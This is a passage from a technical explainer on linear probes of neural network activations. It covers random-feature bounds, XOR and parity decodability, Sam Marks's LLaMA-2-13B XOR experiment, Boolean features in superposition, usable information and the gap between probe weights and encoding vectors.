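The bound gives a sufficient number of features, so even when that number is large, a probe may succeed with fewer. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved how many are necessary when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in m dimensions. They split the target function into polynomial parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the number of random features lies well between m^ℓ and m^(ℓ+1), the best linear readout recovers the parts up to degree ℓ almost completely and essentially nothing of higher degree. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of features, the error falls in steps, with a drop near each whole power of m.

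Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on a quadratic function, the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the other half. For inputs of 20 to 100 dimensions, the fitted readouts did no better than a constant prediction. They prove that this must happen when the input dimension m is large and the number of features is well below m². They then drew each unit's weights along a single input coordinate, to suit a cubic target, and fitted only the readout, which gave an error well below that of a constant prediction. So a probe can succeed on a function of higher degree if the layer's units already point in the right directions.

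The number of training examples imposes the same limit. With unlimited features and a number of examples well above m^ℓ and well below m^(ℓ+1), kernel methods can fit polynomials of degree at most ℓ. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) proved that when the numbers of features and examples are both finite, the smaller one determines the degree. The result also covers inputs made of m random bits, for which the parity of ℓ bits is a polynomial of degree ℓ.

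One example is a function of 50 inputs with 40% of its variance in degree 1, 40% in degree 2, and 10% each in degrees 3 and 4. The second, third and fourth powers of 50 are 2,500, 125,000 and 6.25 million. A layer of width 4,096 lies between the first two, so the theory predicts that a probe with plenty of data reaches an R² of about 0.8, the share of variance in degrees 1 and 2. Recovering the whole function would take far more than 6.25 million features and as many examples. In the simulations, test error rose to a large peak where the number of examples was close to the number of features, so an unregularised probe can do badly on new data at that point even if a good readout exists.

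These results assume that the nonlinearity has a component of every degree involved. A ReLU unit without a bias doesn't, because it is the sum of a linear function and one that stays the same when all inputs change sign. However many such units there are, they give a linear readout no information about the parity of three random bits.

### Parity and the number of independent readouts

Parities matter beyond their use as puzzles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as the counterpart, for functions of bits, of the sine and cosine waves in ordinary Fourier analysis. Every function of m bits is a weighted sum of parities, and for a function with values ±1 the squares of the weights add up to 1. The majority vote of three bits, for instance, is

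½(A + B + C) − ½ABC

A degree-1 readout can use only the first three terms, each of which has a squared weight of ¼, so its R² is 0.75. But its accuracy is 100%, because A + B + C always has the same sign as the majority. So a classifier can succeed on a yes/no factor even when the readout misses much of the factor's variance.

Accuracy is harder to calculate in general than R². In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the case of about m² random features and a similar number of examples. The standard approximation, which treats the features as normally distributed, mispredicts the probe's error for factors that depend on only a few directions of the input, unless squared error is both the training loss and the test metric. Wen and colleagues correct the approximation by adding a few non-normal components for those directions.

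The number of dimensions in a layer, trained or not, also limits how well linear readouts can recover many parities at once. Different parities of random bits are uncorrelated, and *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short proof that a layer needs at least (1 − ε)M dimensions for linear readouts to recover M uncorrelated factors with an average squared error of ε. In a layer with d dimensions, the R² values of all M factors add up to at most d, because each dimension can contribute at most 1 to the sum.

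Twenty bits have 1,048,576 parities, so at width 4,096 the average R² over all of them is at most 0.004. With enough bits, the limit also affects XORs of pairs. One hundred bits form 4,950 pairs, so the average R² of their XORs at the same width is at most 0.83. Hsu applies the same argument to the number of training examples and shows that a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)M of them to achieve error ε on each of M functions.

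Functions other than parity are also hard for random features. Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) point out in *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models* that the kernel norm is often very large for functions that depend strongly on a few directions in the input. A single ReLU unit is such a function. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) proves that random features cannot approximate every ReLU unit unless the number of features grows exponentially with the input's dimension. A network can represent the same function with one unit, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that gradient descent can learn such a unit efficiently.

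### Inputs that vary more in some directions

So far, every bit has had the same influence on the random features. In real data, some properties of the input are much more salient than others, which changes how hard different functions are to decode. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) shows that high-dimensional inputs pose less difficulty when they vary mostly along the directions on which the target depends.

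The formula for decoding difficulty also covers this case. In an input of 100 equally strong bits, the XOR of two bits has a difficulty of about 27,000. If two of the bits instead account for half of the input's total variance and the other 98 share the rest, the difficulty of the XOR of the two strong bits falls to about 43, while a single weak bit has a difficulty of about 500. Random features therefore make the XOR of two strong properties easier to decode than one weak property, even though the weak property is a linear function of the input and the XOR is not.

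Recent work describes the effect of uneven variance more precisely. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) studies inputs whose variance falls from one direction to the next as a power law with exponent α. For α below 1, an effective dimension of about m^(1−α) replaces m, so a target of degree 2 that would need slightly more than m² examples needs only slightly more than m^(2−2α). With m = 1,000 and α = ½, this reduces the number of examples from the order of a million to the order of a thousand. If α is greater than 1, the effective dimension no longer grows with m. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) finds that when a target depends mainly on the directions of greatest variance, part of its error disappears between the whole-number steps of the staircase.

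### Which accurate probes are uninformative

An accurate probe is weak evidence of linear encoding when the factor is a low-degree function of a few salient properties of the input, such as the position of a large object, the XOR of two conspicuous attributes, or a majority vote over a few such attributes. A probe on a wide random layer would recover these factors on new data, so the probability of success without linear encoding is close to 1, and so is the likelihood ratio.

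A probe's success is more informative when decoding the factor would take a very large number of random features, as with parities of many bits or functions that depend on a narrow and faint direction. A random layer of realistic width almost never makes such factors linearly decodable. In Rahimi and Recht's experiments, even 5,000 cosine features left an error of 11.6% on a forest-cover dataset, where an exact kernel method reached 2.2%. If a probe succeeds on a factor this hard to decode from random features, the network probably has features suited to it, supplied by training or by the network's design.

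How hard a function is to decode from random features also depends on what counts as the input. Whether a chess king is in check is a very complicated function of the pixels in a photograph of the board, but a much simpler function of the list of pieces and their squares. An accurate probe for "check" in an image network would therefore rule out random features of the pixels as the explanation. But earlier layers could still have computed the pieces' positions, and later units might have mixed this information nonlinearly. That could make "check" linearly decodable even if the network never computed it for any purpose.

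Even when a function would take many random features to decode linearly, a successful probe doesn't guarantee that the network encodes it linearly. A network that has learned the parity of 20 bits could represent the parity along one axis and the product of the parity and another feature along a second. A linear probe would decode the parity perfectly, but the product would break the linear encoding, as it did in the cube.

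## Language models and the XOR of unrelated features

A random layer makes the XOR of two salient features easy to decode, but it isn't obvious that a trained language model would also make the XOR of two unrelated features decodable. In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested this, expecting that it would not.

Marks set out to refute Rohin Shah's claim that language models often represent the XOR of two features linearly, even when it has no obvious use, though not for every pair of features. Shah made the claim in a discussion of a Google DeepMind paper on contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a model's representation of truth without using labels. The method gives the model each question twice, once followed by "true" and once by "false". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that a linear probe can't simply read off the answer word,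 and then fits a probe that gives opposite results for the two versions. When the researchers added "banana" or "shed" to the questions at random, the method found a probe that tracked the added word. To give opposite results for two versions of the same question, that probe had to read the XOR of "banana" and "true". Marks doubted that a linear probe could do this, which prompted Shah's claim.

### The experiment

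Marks ran LLaMA-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, on 1,500 statements about where cities are and their 1,500 negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and each negation had the same prefix as its original. Every text had three yes/no features: whether it began with "Alice:", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. Marks recorded the layer 14 activation on the final token, which was always a full stop, then trained logistic-regression probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest.

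The probe for the XOR of the prefix and the negation was almost perfectly accurate. Marks chose this pair because its XOR has no natural meaning. The XOR of negation and truth, by contrast, is true exactly when the city is in the named country, and a model might well compute that anyway.

There were fewer training texts (2,400) than dimensions in the layer, so only the accuracy on the 600 held-out texts is evidence. Many statements were in the training set while their negations were in the test set, but this overlap can't explain the result. A statement and its negation have the same prefix and therefore opposite XOR labels, so a probe that had only memorised cities would do worse than chance.

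Marks also put the names at the end of the statements. Another variant used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In every case, probes decoded the XORs perfectly or almost perfectly.

In another variant, Marks copied the averaging step of contrast-consistent search. This meant subtracting the mean activation of the negated texts from the activation of each negated text, and doing the same separately for the texts without "not". This prevents a linear probe from decoding the negation accurately, but the XOR of prefix and negation remained decodable. We can see why with the cube from the first section if A is the prefix, B is the negation, and we centre the points with B false and the points with B true separately.

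| A | B | XOR | In the cube | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (−½, 0, −½) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (½, 0, ½) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (−½, 0, ½) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | (½, 0, −½) |

The four points now form a square whose axes are A and the XOR. B is the XOR of those two axes, so no line can separate its two classes. Centring removes the average shift that B causes but leaves B's interaction with A.

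The XOR was much less salient than the features. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, the negation appeared along the first direction and the prefix along the third, while the XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

Others had less success reproducing the result. One researcher used a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews with the same two prefixes. Probes for the prefix and for the review's sentiment exceeded 90% accuracy, but a probe for their XOR reached at most 75%. Another group tested Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

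### Shuffled weights and random networks

An XOR probe can reach 75% accuracy without any interaction between the features, because "A or B" is linearly decodable even on the flat square and matches the XOR on three of the four kinds of input. A probe's accuracy is evidence about the XOR only if it exceeds 75%.

To test whether a wide network would produce XORs by chance, Marks shuffled the values in each of LLaMA-2-13B's weight arrays along the last dimension. This erased what the model had learned but kept many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still decode the prefix and the negation, because each word kept the same scrambled embedding every time it appeared. The XOR probe did not exceed 75% accuracy. Width, architecture and the spread of the weights are therefore not enough to make this XOR decodable, at least with this amount of training data, which suggests that something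 else about the trained weights matters.

Probes for truth in the shuffled model scored below 50%. Marks suggested that splitting a balanced dataset caused this. If the training set happens to contain too many true statements about India, the test set contains too few, and a probe that learned to associate India with truth will be wrong more often than right. Marks later repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs to check that a larger dataset avoids the problem.

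The control doesn't show that the trained model computes the XOR for a purpose. One reader of Marks's results objected that training could produce general representations that make many functions linearly decodable, and that a shuffled model would lack those representations too.

Another reader passed vectors of 1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised ReLU blocks with skip connections (each block adds its output to its input). The XOR of two entries was decodable when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when all the entries were independent.

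The random-feature calculation in the previous section gives the same pattern. If the 100 entries are five copies of 20 bits instead of 100 independent bits, each bit has five times as much influence on the variance of a unit's input, and the calculated difficulty of an XOR falls from about 27,000 to about 1,060. Trained language models often represent information redundantly, which could make XORs readable without any training pressure to compute them, but the reader who ran the test doubted that real models have enough redundancy for this.

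### How small an interaction is enough

The average activations for the four combinations of two features can always be written as

h = h₀ + A·a + B·b + AB·c

where A and B are 0 or 1. The vector c is the amount by which the shift from switching A on changes when B is also on. If c is zero, the four averages form a parallelogram and, as on the square, no linear score can separate the XOR. If c is not a combination of a and b, some weight vector w satisfies w·a = 1, w·b = 1 and w·c = −2. Then

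w·(h − h₀) = A + B − 2AB

which is exactly the XOR. No neuron has to compute the XOR itself. A neuron that computes "A and B", "A or B" or almost any other nonlinear function of the two contributes to c, and any such contribution can serve.

Real activations scatter around these averages, so a small c makes the readout less reliable. Suppose that c is at right angles to a and b, and that the activations scatter along it with standard deviation σ. The readout must multiply that direction by 2/|c|, which adds noise of 2σ/|c| to a score that should be 0 or 1. If the scatter in other directions is negligible, the accuracy is

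Φ(|c| / 4σ)

or about 98% when |c| is eight times σ.

This is easy to achieve when activations have many entries. If the scatter is independent across 5,120 entries, a difference of only 0.11σ in each entry gives a vector c of length 8σ, because |c| grows with the square root of the number of entries. This figure is optimistic, because real scatter is not independent across entries and a probe has to learn w from data. Still, a systematic interaction too small to notice in any one neuron can support a nearly perfect probe.

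Marks's result therefore implies that the prefix and the negation interact, so neither can be linearly encoded exactly. The encoding could still be approximately linear, because the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how large c is compared with a and b. The XOR's low salience suggests that c is small.

### Four explanations

Marks and the readers who replied proposed several sources for this interaction.

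The simplest explanation is that the XOR is linearly separable by chance. Later layers apply many nonlinear functions to the features in earlier layers, and in a space of thousands of dimensions, some direction may happen to separate the XOR. The result from the shuffled model counts against this explanation, although chance could still play a part once training has made the features more redundant.

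A second explanation is interference. An attention head, which copies information from one token to another, may help bring in both A and B. Its attention weights add up to 1, so when it attends to the source of B, it attends less to the source of A and writes A more weakly. Similarly, a neuron that responds to both features may respond less to A when B has already activated it. The shift for A then depends on B, even though no part of the network is dedicated to computing their XOR.

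Marks gave most weight to a third explanation, that the probe combines signals from many useful features. If A is "the first name is Michael" and B is "the last name is Jordan", it is useful for a model to compute "A and B", which identifies Michael Jordan. A probe can then subtract twice this feature from A + B to get the XOR. No such feature exists for "Alice" and "not", but many other features might each correlate slightly with the combination, and a probe could add them up. Marks was still surprised that such indirect signals would produce nearly perfect accuracy.

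The fourth explanation is that computing XORs is useful in general. Shah pointed out that if a layer has separate directions for A, B and their XOR, later layers can read any Boolean function of A and B linearly. Early layers run before the model has determined which function a particular text requires, so training might favour computing many combinations in advance and discarding most of them later.

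| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Chance in a wide layer | XORs are also decodable in untrained networks of the same width |
| Interference | XORs appear in a hand-built network that computes only other features, and grow stronger as more features share its neurons |
| Pooled signals | Removing features that correlate with "A and B" lowers the accuracy of the XOR probe |
| General-purpose computation | XORs fade in models trained to be sparse, and removing them harms the learning of new tasks from examples in the prompt |

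Marks's experiments directly test only the first of these predictions. The XOR's low salience fits all four explanations, since even a generally useful XOR would matter less to the model's predictions than the features themselves.

### The number of possible XORs

If a model made the XOR of every pair of decodable features decodable, those XORs could in turn be combined with other features. For example, the XOR of A with "B XOR C" is a three-way XOR. N features have 2^N − N − 1 XORs of two or more features, which is four for three features and more than a million for 20. Marks considered this a reason to find the general claim shocking, because it would mean that models contain exponentially more than researchers had supposed.

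Shah expected incidental XORs to become weaker as they combine more features, so that pairs might be decodable while most larger combinations are not. Random features behave this way, since each extra bit makes a parity much harder to decode. Shah also thought larger combinations would be less useful for predicting text, so training would devote fewer resources to them.

Marks objected to the argument from usefulness because the pairwise XORs in the experiments already seemed useless. A model that computes them as part of a general strategy would therefore need some way to combine basic features without also combining their XORs. Shah replied that this needs no special mechanism, because if training gives useful features larger weights, combinations of features with smaller weights will be weaker anyway.

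The most extreme version of the claim is mathematically impossible. Another reader showed that if n features occur in all 2^n combinations, linear readouts of all their XORs require at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. The proof uses a table of 1s and −1s with a row for each combination of feature values and a column for each XOR. If all the readouts work, their scores form a second table with the same signs. This second table has rank at most d + 1, because each score is computed from d activation entries and a threshold. Forster proved that any table with these signs has rank at least 2^n divided by the spectral norm of the original table, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. That norm is 2^(n/2), so the rank is at least 2^(n/2).

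At width 5,120, this allows at most 24 features. The result doesn't apply directly to features that are almost always off, because most of their combinations never occur. It also doesn't rule out the XORs of pairs, since 24 features form only 276 pairs.

### Boolean combinations in superposition

Later work has studied the question mainly through theory and small trained networks. It distinguishes between combinations that can be read from storage alone and those that require a nonlinear step.

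ANDs and ORs need only storage. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how wide a layer must be for every pairwise AND to be readable when it stores m features along random directions and k of them are active. Each readout adds the directions of its two features and applies a threshold. With the best threshold, all the readouts are correct with high probability once the width exceeds approximately

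k·(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

For 100,000 features with 20 active, the formula gives about 2,900 dimensions for five billion ANDs. This is a rough estimate because the formula is exact only in the limit of large k and m/k. The functions covered do not include XOR, which no such threshold can produce.

A random nonlinear layer can supply the missing interaction. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights and no biases makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable if few features are active at once. The readout gives a neuron a positive weight if its input weights for the two features have the same sign, and a negative weight otherwise. When both features are active, input weights of the same sign reinforce each other and opposite ones partly cancel, so the positively weighted neurons respond more strongly on average. When at most one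 is active, the two groups respond equally on average. The error falls roughly as 1/√d. Subtracting twice the AND from A + B then gives the XOR. Hänni and colleagues suggested that this could explain Marks's findings.

This theorem assumes sparse features, which may explain why the XOR probe still failed in the shuffled LLaMA. In the random networks with inputs of 1 and −1, every entry affected every neuron, so all the entries outside the XOR added noise to the readout. The shuffled model may have had the same problem.

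Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network with 100 yes/no inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons from which a linear layer had to read all the pairwise ANDs. After training, each neuron's input weights took only two values, about 0.1 and −0.25 in a typical case, assigned with no apparent pattern. Every neuron contributed to every AND. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to which of the two have positive weights. With a bias of 0.05 and the other inputs ignored, the following weights on the groups' average responses read out different functions.

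| Function to read out | Both positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Neither positive | Length of weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 8.0 |
| First input | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 6.8 |
| XOR | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 16.3 |

The network learned only to make ANDs readable, but the same neurons make the XOR readable too. So if a language model computes some Boolean functions of its features because they are useful, others may become readable as a by-product. The XOR needs larger weights than a single input does, so a regularised probe will usually learn the single input when both fit the training labels.

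Newgas found similar readouts when the first layer kept its random initial weights. Training the layer reduced the error only by a constant factor. The approach worked less well when more inputs were active. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error grows as s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs. With ten or more of the 100 inputs active, the trained network began to learn poorer solutions, such as adding the two inputs instead of computing their AND. Combinations of three inputs require eight groups of neurons instead of four, and their errors grow quickly, which supports Shah's expectation that larger XORs fade.

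These results concern what a probe can read, which requires much less of a network than computing features for its own later use. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Newgas, Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a construction that computes m′ pairwise ANDs with on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons, while merely storing that many features can take as few as log m′. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, likewise report that, for certain families of sparse Boolean tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute the results than to store them. A probe avoids part of this requirement because the researcher supplies new weights for each function. Newgas made the readout layer large for this reason. Even if someone can train an accurate probe for any of five billion combinations, the network may not contain weights that use any of them.

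It is less clear how often training leads networks to compute more functions than they have neurons. An earlier toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's advantage to noise that mixed the inputs, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained the toy model on the fourth power of its errors, which penalises large errors more heavily, and the network learned a solution similar to the sparse random codes of Hänni and colleagues. Interference between features that share neurons is therefore a plausible source of XORs in trained networks, but these small models can't show whether it produced the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B.

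## What an accurate probe establishes and what it leaves open

A probe's high accuracy on held-out inputs shows that the activations carry information about the factor, at least for inputs like those in the dataset. This is true of the XOR probe in LLaMA-2-13B even if the model has no use for that XOR. If the probe is linear, its accuracy also shows that a later layer could extract this information with a single weighted sum. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to a full account of the network's computation. An accurate linear probe supports the two lowest levels, presence and accessibility. It doesn't show which vector, if any, encodes the feature, or whether the network uses the feature.

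If the favourable reviews in a dataset tend to be longer, a probe for sentiment may be detecting length instead, and its accuracy would then drop on reviews where length doesn't predict sentiment.

### Probe scores as a lower bound on information

The mutual information between a factor z and an activation h is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about z. Nobody can calculate it exactly without the true distribution of inputs, but a probe gives a lower bound. As Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out,

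I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − cross-entropy of the probe

H(z) is the uncertainty about the factor before anyone sees the activation. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe assigns to the correct answer. The cross-entropy exceeds the true uncertainty that remains after seeing the activation by the divergence between the probe's probabilities and the correct ones. This divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is never too high.

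In one of their experiments, a probe predicted the part of speech of English words from the activations of BERT, a language model. Uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits without the activations, and the probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits, so the activations held at least about 3.38 bits of information about it. Accuracy alone also gives a lower bound. For a yes/no factor that is true half the time, 95% accuracy implies that the activations hold at least 0.71 of the possible 1 bit.

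A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound on the information that activations hold about a factor, so Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers who want to measure this information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. But they also showed that this makes the result uninformative about the network. Processing a sentence cannot add information about the factor, and if the network gives every sentence different activations, someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. The activations then hold exactly as much information about the factor as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would give the same result for BERT, for an untrained network that keeps all inputs distinct, and for the raw text.

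Real probes fall short of this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which assigns one fixed vector to each word. Their part-of-speech probes extracted more information from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In theory BERT's activations hold at least as much information, because they also identify the word, so the deficit in the other languages must arise because probes are hard to train on limited data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that research should measure how easy information is to extract.

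### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a measure by restricting the predictor. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(z | h) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V achieves with the activation, and H_V(z) the lowest that any member achieves without it. The usable information, or V-information, is

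I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of the factor. The R² of a linear regression probe therefore already measures usable information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions hold the same information about the sender's plans. But the encrypted version has almost no usable information for a reader who can only understand ordinary language, so decrypting the message increases its usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity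 via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where a highly nonlinear code can contain a lot of information but little that is usable.

The square and the cube from the first section illustrate this measure when V is the family of linear classifiers and all four kinds of input are equally common.

| | Information about the XOR | Linearly usable information about the XOR | Linearly usable information about A | Is A linearly encoded? |
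|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Cube | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |

On the square, the best linear classifier for the XOR gives every corner a probability of one half. A nonlinear layer that adds the third coordinate creates one bit of usable information about the XOR without changing the total information. For A, the usable information is one bit in both cases, but only the square encodes A linearly. A linear probe's score therefore has a precise meaning as usable information, but it does not measure linear encoding.

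It is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors, if the weights and activations have bounded norms, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, whatever the width of the layer.

### Why the probe's weights differ from the encoding vector

In the cat example from the first section, the readout pointed away from the encoding vector because it had to ignore a second feature. Noise and other factors can tilt a probe's weights in the same way. Suppose the activation is

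h = z·v + n

where n contains the noise and the effects of other factors, has covariance matrix Σ and is independent of z. The score w·h then contains the signal z(w·v) and noise with variance wᵀΣw. The best readout maximises the ratio

(w·v)² / (wᵀΣw)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most vᵀΣ⁻¹v, and it reaches that maximum only when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹v. This optimal readout is parallel to v if the noise has the same variance in every direction or v is a principal direction of the noise. Otherwise it tilts away from v.

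Consider two units with v = (1, 0), so that only the first unit depends on the factor, which is 1 or −1 with equal chance. Let the noise in each unit have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Then

Σ⁻¹v = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

The probe gives the second unit a weight of −0.8 relative to the first because the second unit contains information about the noise in the first, though alone it contains none about the factor. Subtracting 0.8 times the second unit reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.36 and, if the noise is normally distributed, raises accuracy from 84% to 95%. The resulting weight vector is 39 degrees away from v.

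Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) solved the general two-unit case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If the noise has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the second unit's weight relative to the first's is −c·s₁/s₂. When c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, this relative weight is −2.4. A researcher who took a large weight as a sign that the network stores the factor in that unit would then pick the wrong one.

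Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two channels for which the best classifier has weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The first channel's correlation with the class is 0.83 and the second's is only 0.04, but the weighted sum reaches 0.92. They also show how to get from the readout back to a pattern in the activations. For any score s = w·h, there is exactly one vector a such that subtracting a·s from the centred activation leaves a remainder uncorrelated with s:

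a = Σ_h·w / Var(s)

Here Σ_h is the covariance of the activations themselves, including the variation that the factor causes. In the two-unit example,

Σ_h·w = (2 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1.36, 0)

and Var(s) is also 1.36, so a = (1, 0), which is the encoding vector. For an ordinary least-squares probe on a yes/no factor, a is parallel to the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the conversion also works for linear discriminant analysis, another common way to fit a classifier. So researchers who want to estimate an encoding vector can often subtract class means and skip the probe.

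In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the weights of a linear classifier with the difference of means as estimates of how trained image networks encode a concept. They added a visible timestamp to some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and varied the parts of computer-generated birds. Because they could produce the same image with and without each concept, they knew how the concept changed the activations. Across the convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the classifier weights separated the classes better than the difference of means did, but were further from the true direction of change.

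However, calculating the vector a doesn't show that the network encodes the factor linearly. The formula returns a vector for every readout, because it requires only that the remainder be uncorrelated with the score, and the remainder can still depend on the factor. For A in the cube, the formula returns (1, 0, 0), which is only the average of the two actual shifts, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). If z is correlated with other factors in the dataset, the difference of means also includes part of their encoding vectors.

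### Changes of coordinates

Readouts and encoding vectors also transform differently under a change of coordinates. Suppose we replace each activation h with h′ = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. Multiplying one coordinate by ten, as in the first section, is a simple case. An encoding vector v becomes Mv, because two activations that differed by v now differ by Mv. A readout w must become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores.

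In the two-unit example, we can subtract 0.8 times the second unit from the first and leave the second unchanged. The encoding vector is still (1, 0), but the best readout changes from (1, −0.8) to (1, 0). The angle between them falls from 39 degrees to zero, although the activations contain the same information.

Yao and colleagues prove that no formula can convert a probe's weights alone into a nonzero displacement consistently across all coordinate systems. A consistent formula needs another input, such as the covariance matrix that Haufe and colleagues use, which changes with the coordinates. The usual penalty on large weights also depends on the coordinates, so training regularised probes before and after rescaling can produce different readouts.

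Some parts of a network have no preferred coordinates. In basic dot-product attention, multiplying the query vectors by any invertible matrix and the key vectors by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between vectors in those parts are not properties of the function the model computes.

This affects steering, in which researchers add a vector to an activation to change the model's output. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe's weights directly a "type mismatch", because weights measure activations and are not displacements of them. Their alternative applies to activations from which a softmax computes output probabilities. It adds the weights to the average output embedding that the model predicts, then finds the activation that would produce the new average. When they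 steered the language model Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs, adding the weights directly raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to", while the alternative moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

Any invertible change of coordinates preserves both linear decodability and linear encoding. If the shift for a factor depends on context in one coordinate system, it does so in all of them, so no choice of coordinates can make a factor linearly encoded if it is only linearly decodable.

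### The case for linear probes

The main reason to prefer linear probes to more complex ones is that later layers also apply linear maps to activations. Each neuron in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and attention heads compute their queries, keys and values the same way. A linearly decodable factor is therefore available in one step, while a factor that only a deep probe can find would need further processing.

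But a layer can easily make far more factors available than later layers have weights to read, as with the pairwise ANDs. The direction that best separates two classes may also have little influence on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes steering failures to separating directions that do not align with the model's own output map.

Another argument for simple probes is that they can do less of the computing themselves. A deep enough probe could recognise objects from raw pixels, so its success would be little evidence about the network. Pimentel and colleagues reject this argument when the aim is to measure information, since a probe that learns the task has still found information in the activations. The argument applies again when the aim is to measure usable information, which is the information a given class of probes can extract, because the choice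 of probe then determines which question the researcher is asking.

Nonlinear probes of the Othello network could tell black pieces from white, and a researcher with only those results might have concluded that the network keeps track of colour. Linear probes did poorly on colour but well on whether a piece belonged to the current player, which suggested a description of the board closer to the one the network had learned.

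However, the layer may compute random nonlinear features that even a linear probe can combine. The argument therefore justifies trusting a linear probe more than a deep one on the same activations, but a high score may still come from incidental features.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes the more ambitious argument that linear structure is unavoidable because transformers, the architecture of most language models, pass information through linear maps, including the final one that turns activations into a score for each possible next token. The paper calls a feature communicable if it occurs in several contexts and some weighted sum of these scores depends only on the feature's value. It then proves that the relevant part of the activation lies in the same subspace in every context.

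A weighted sum of the output scores is also a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with a weight vector w that is the same in every context. So only the activation's component along w affects the sum.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the definition of a communicable feature already includes linear decodability, so the theorem cannot explain why features are linearly decodable. Also, "relevant" means only "visible to this readout". In the cube, A satisfies the theorem with w = (1, 0, 0), because the first coordinate is always 1 when A is true. The third coordinate still changes in opposite directions depending on B, but w gives it zero weight, so the theorem establishes a fixed readout without establishing that A shifts the activations by a fixed vector.

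In an experiment that supports part of their case, Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. In some runs this network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In other runs the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and linear probes succeeded. A linear output layer thus requires the model's answers to be linearly decodable from the final activations, which a nonlinear output layer doesn't. This requirement applies less strictly in the middle of a transformer, where nonlinear neurons take most of the activations as input. It also doesn't apply to factors that don't affect the output.

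Their comparison of names and descriptions comes closer to testing the encoding. In LLaMA3-8B, they measured the similarity between the activation for a name such as "France" and activations for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four sets of categories, including animals and emotions, the name was on average more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads. This measurement required no fitted weight vector, so it is better evidence of shared directions than probe accuracy. But a higher average similarity does not mean that the concept adds the same vector in every context.

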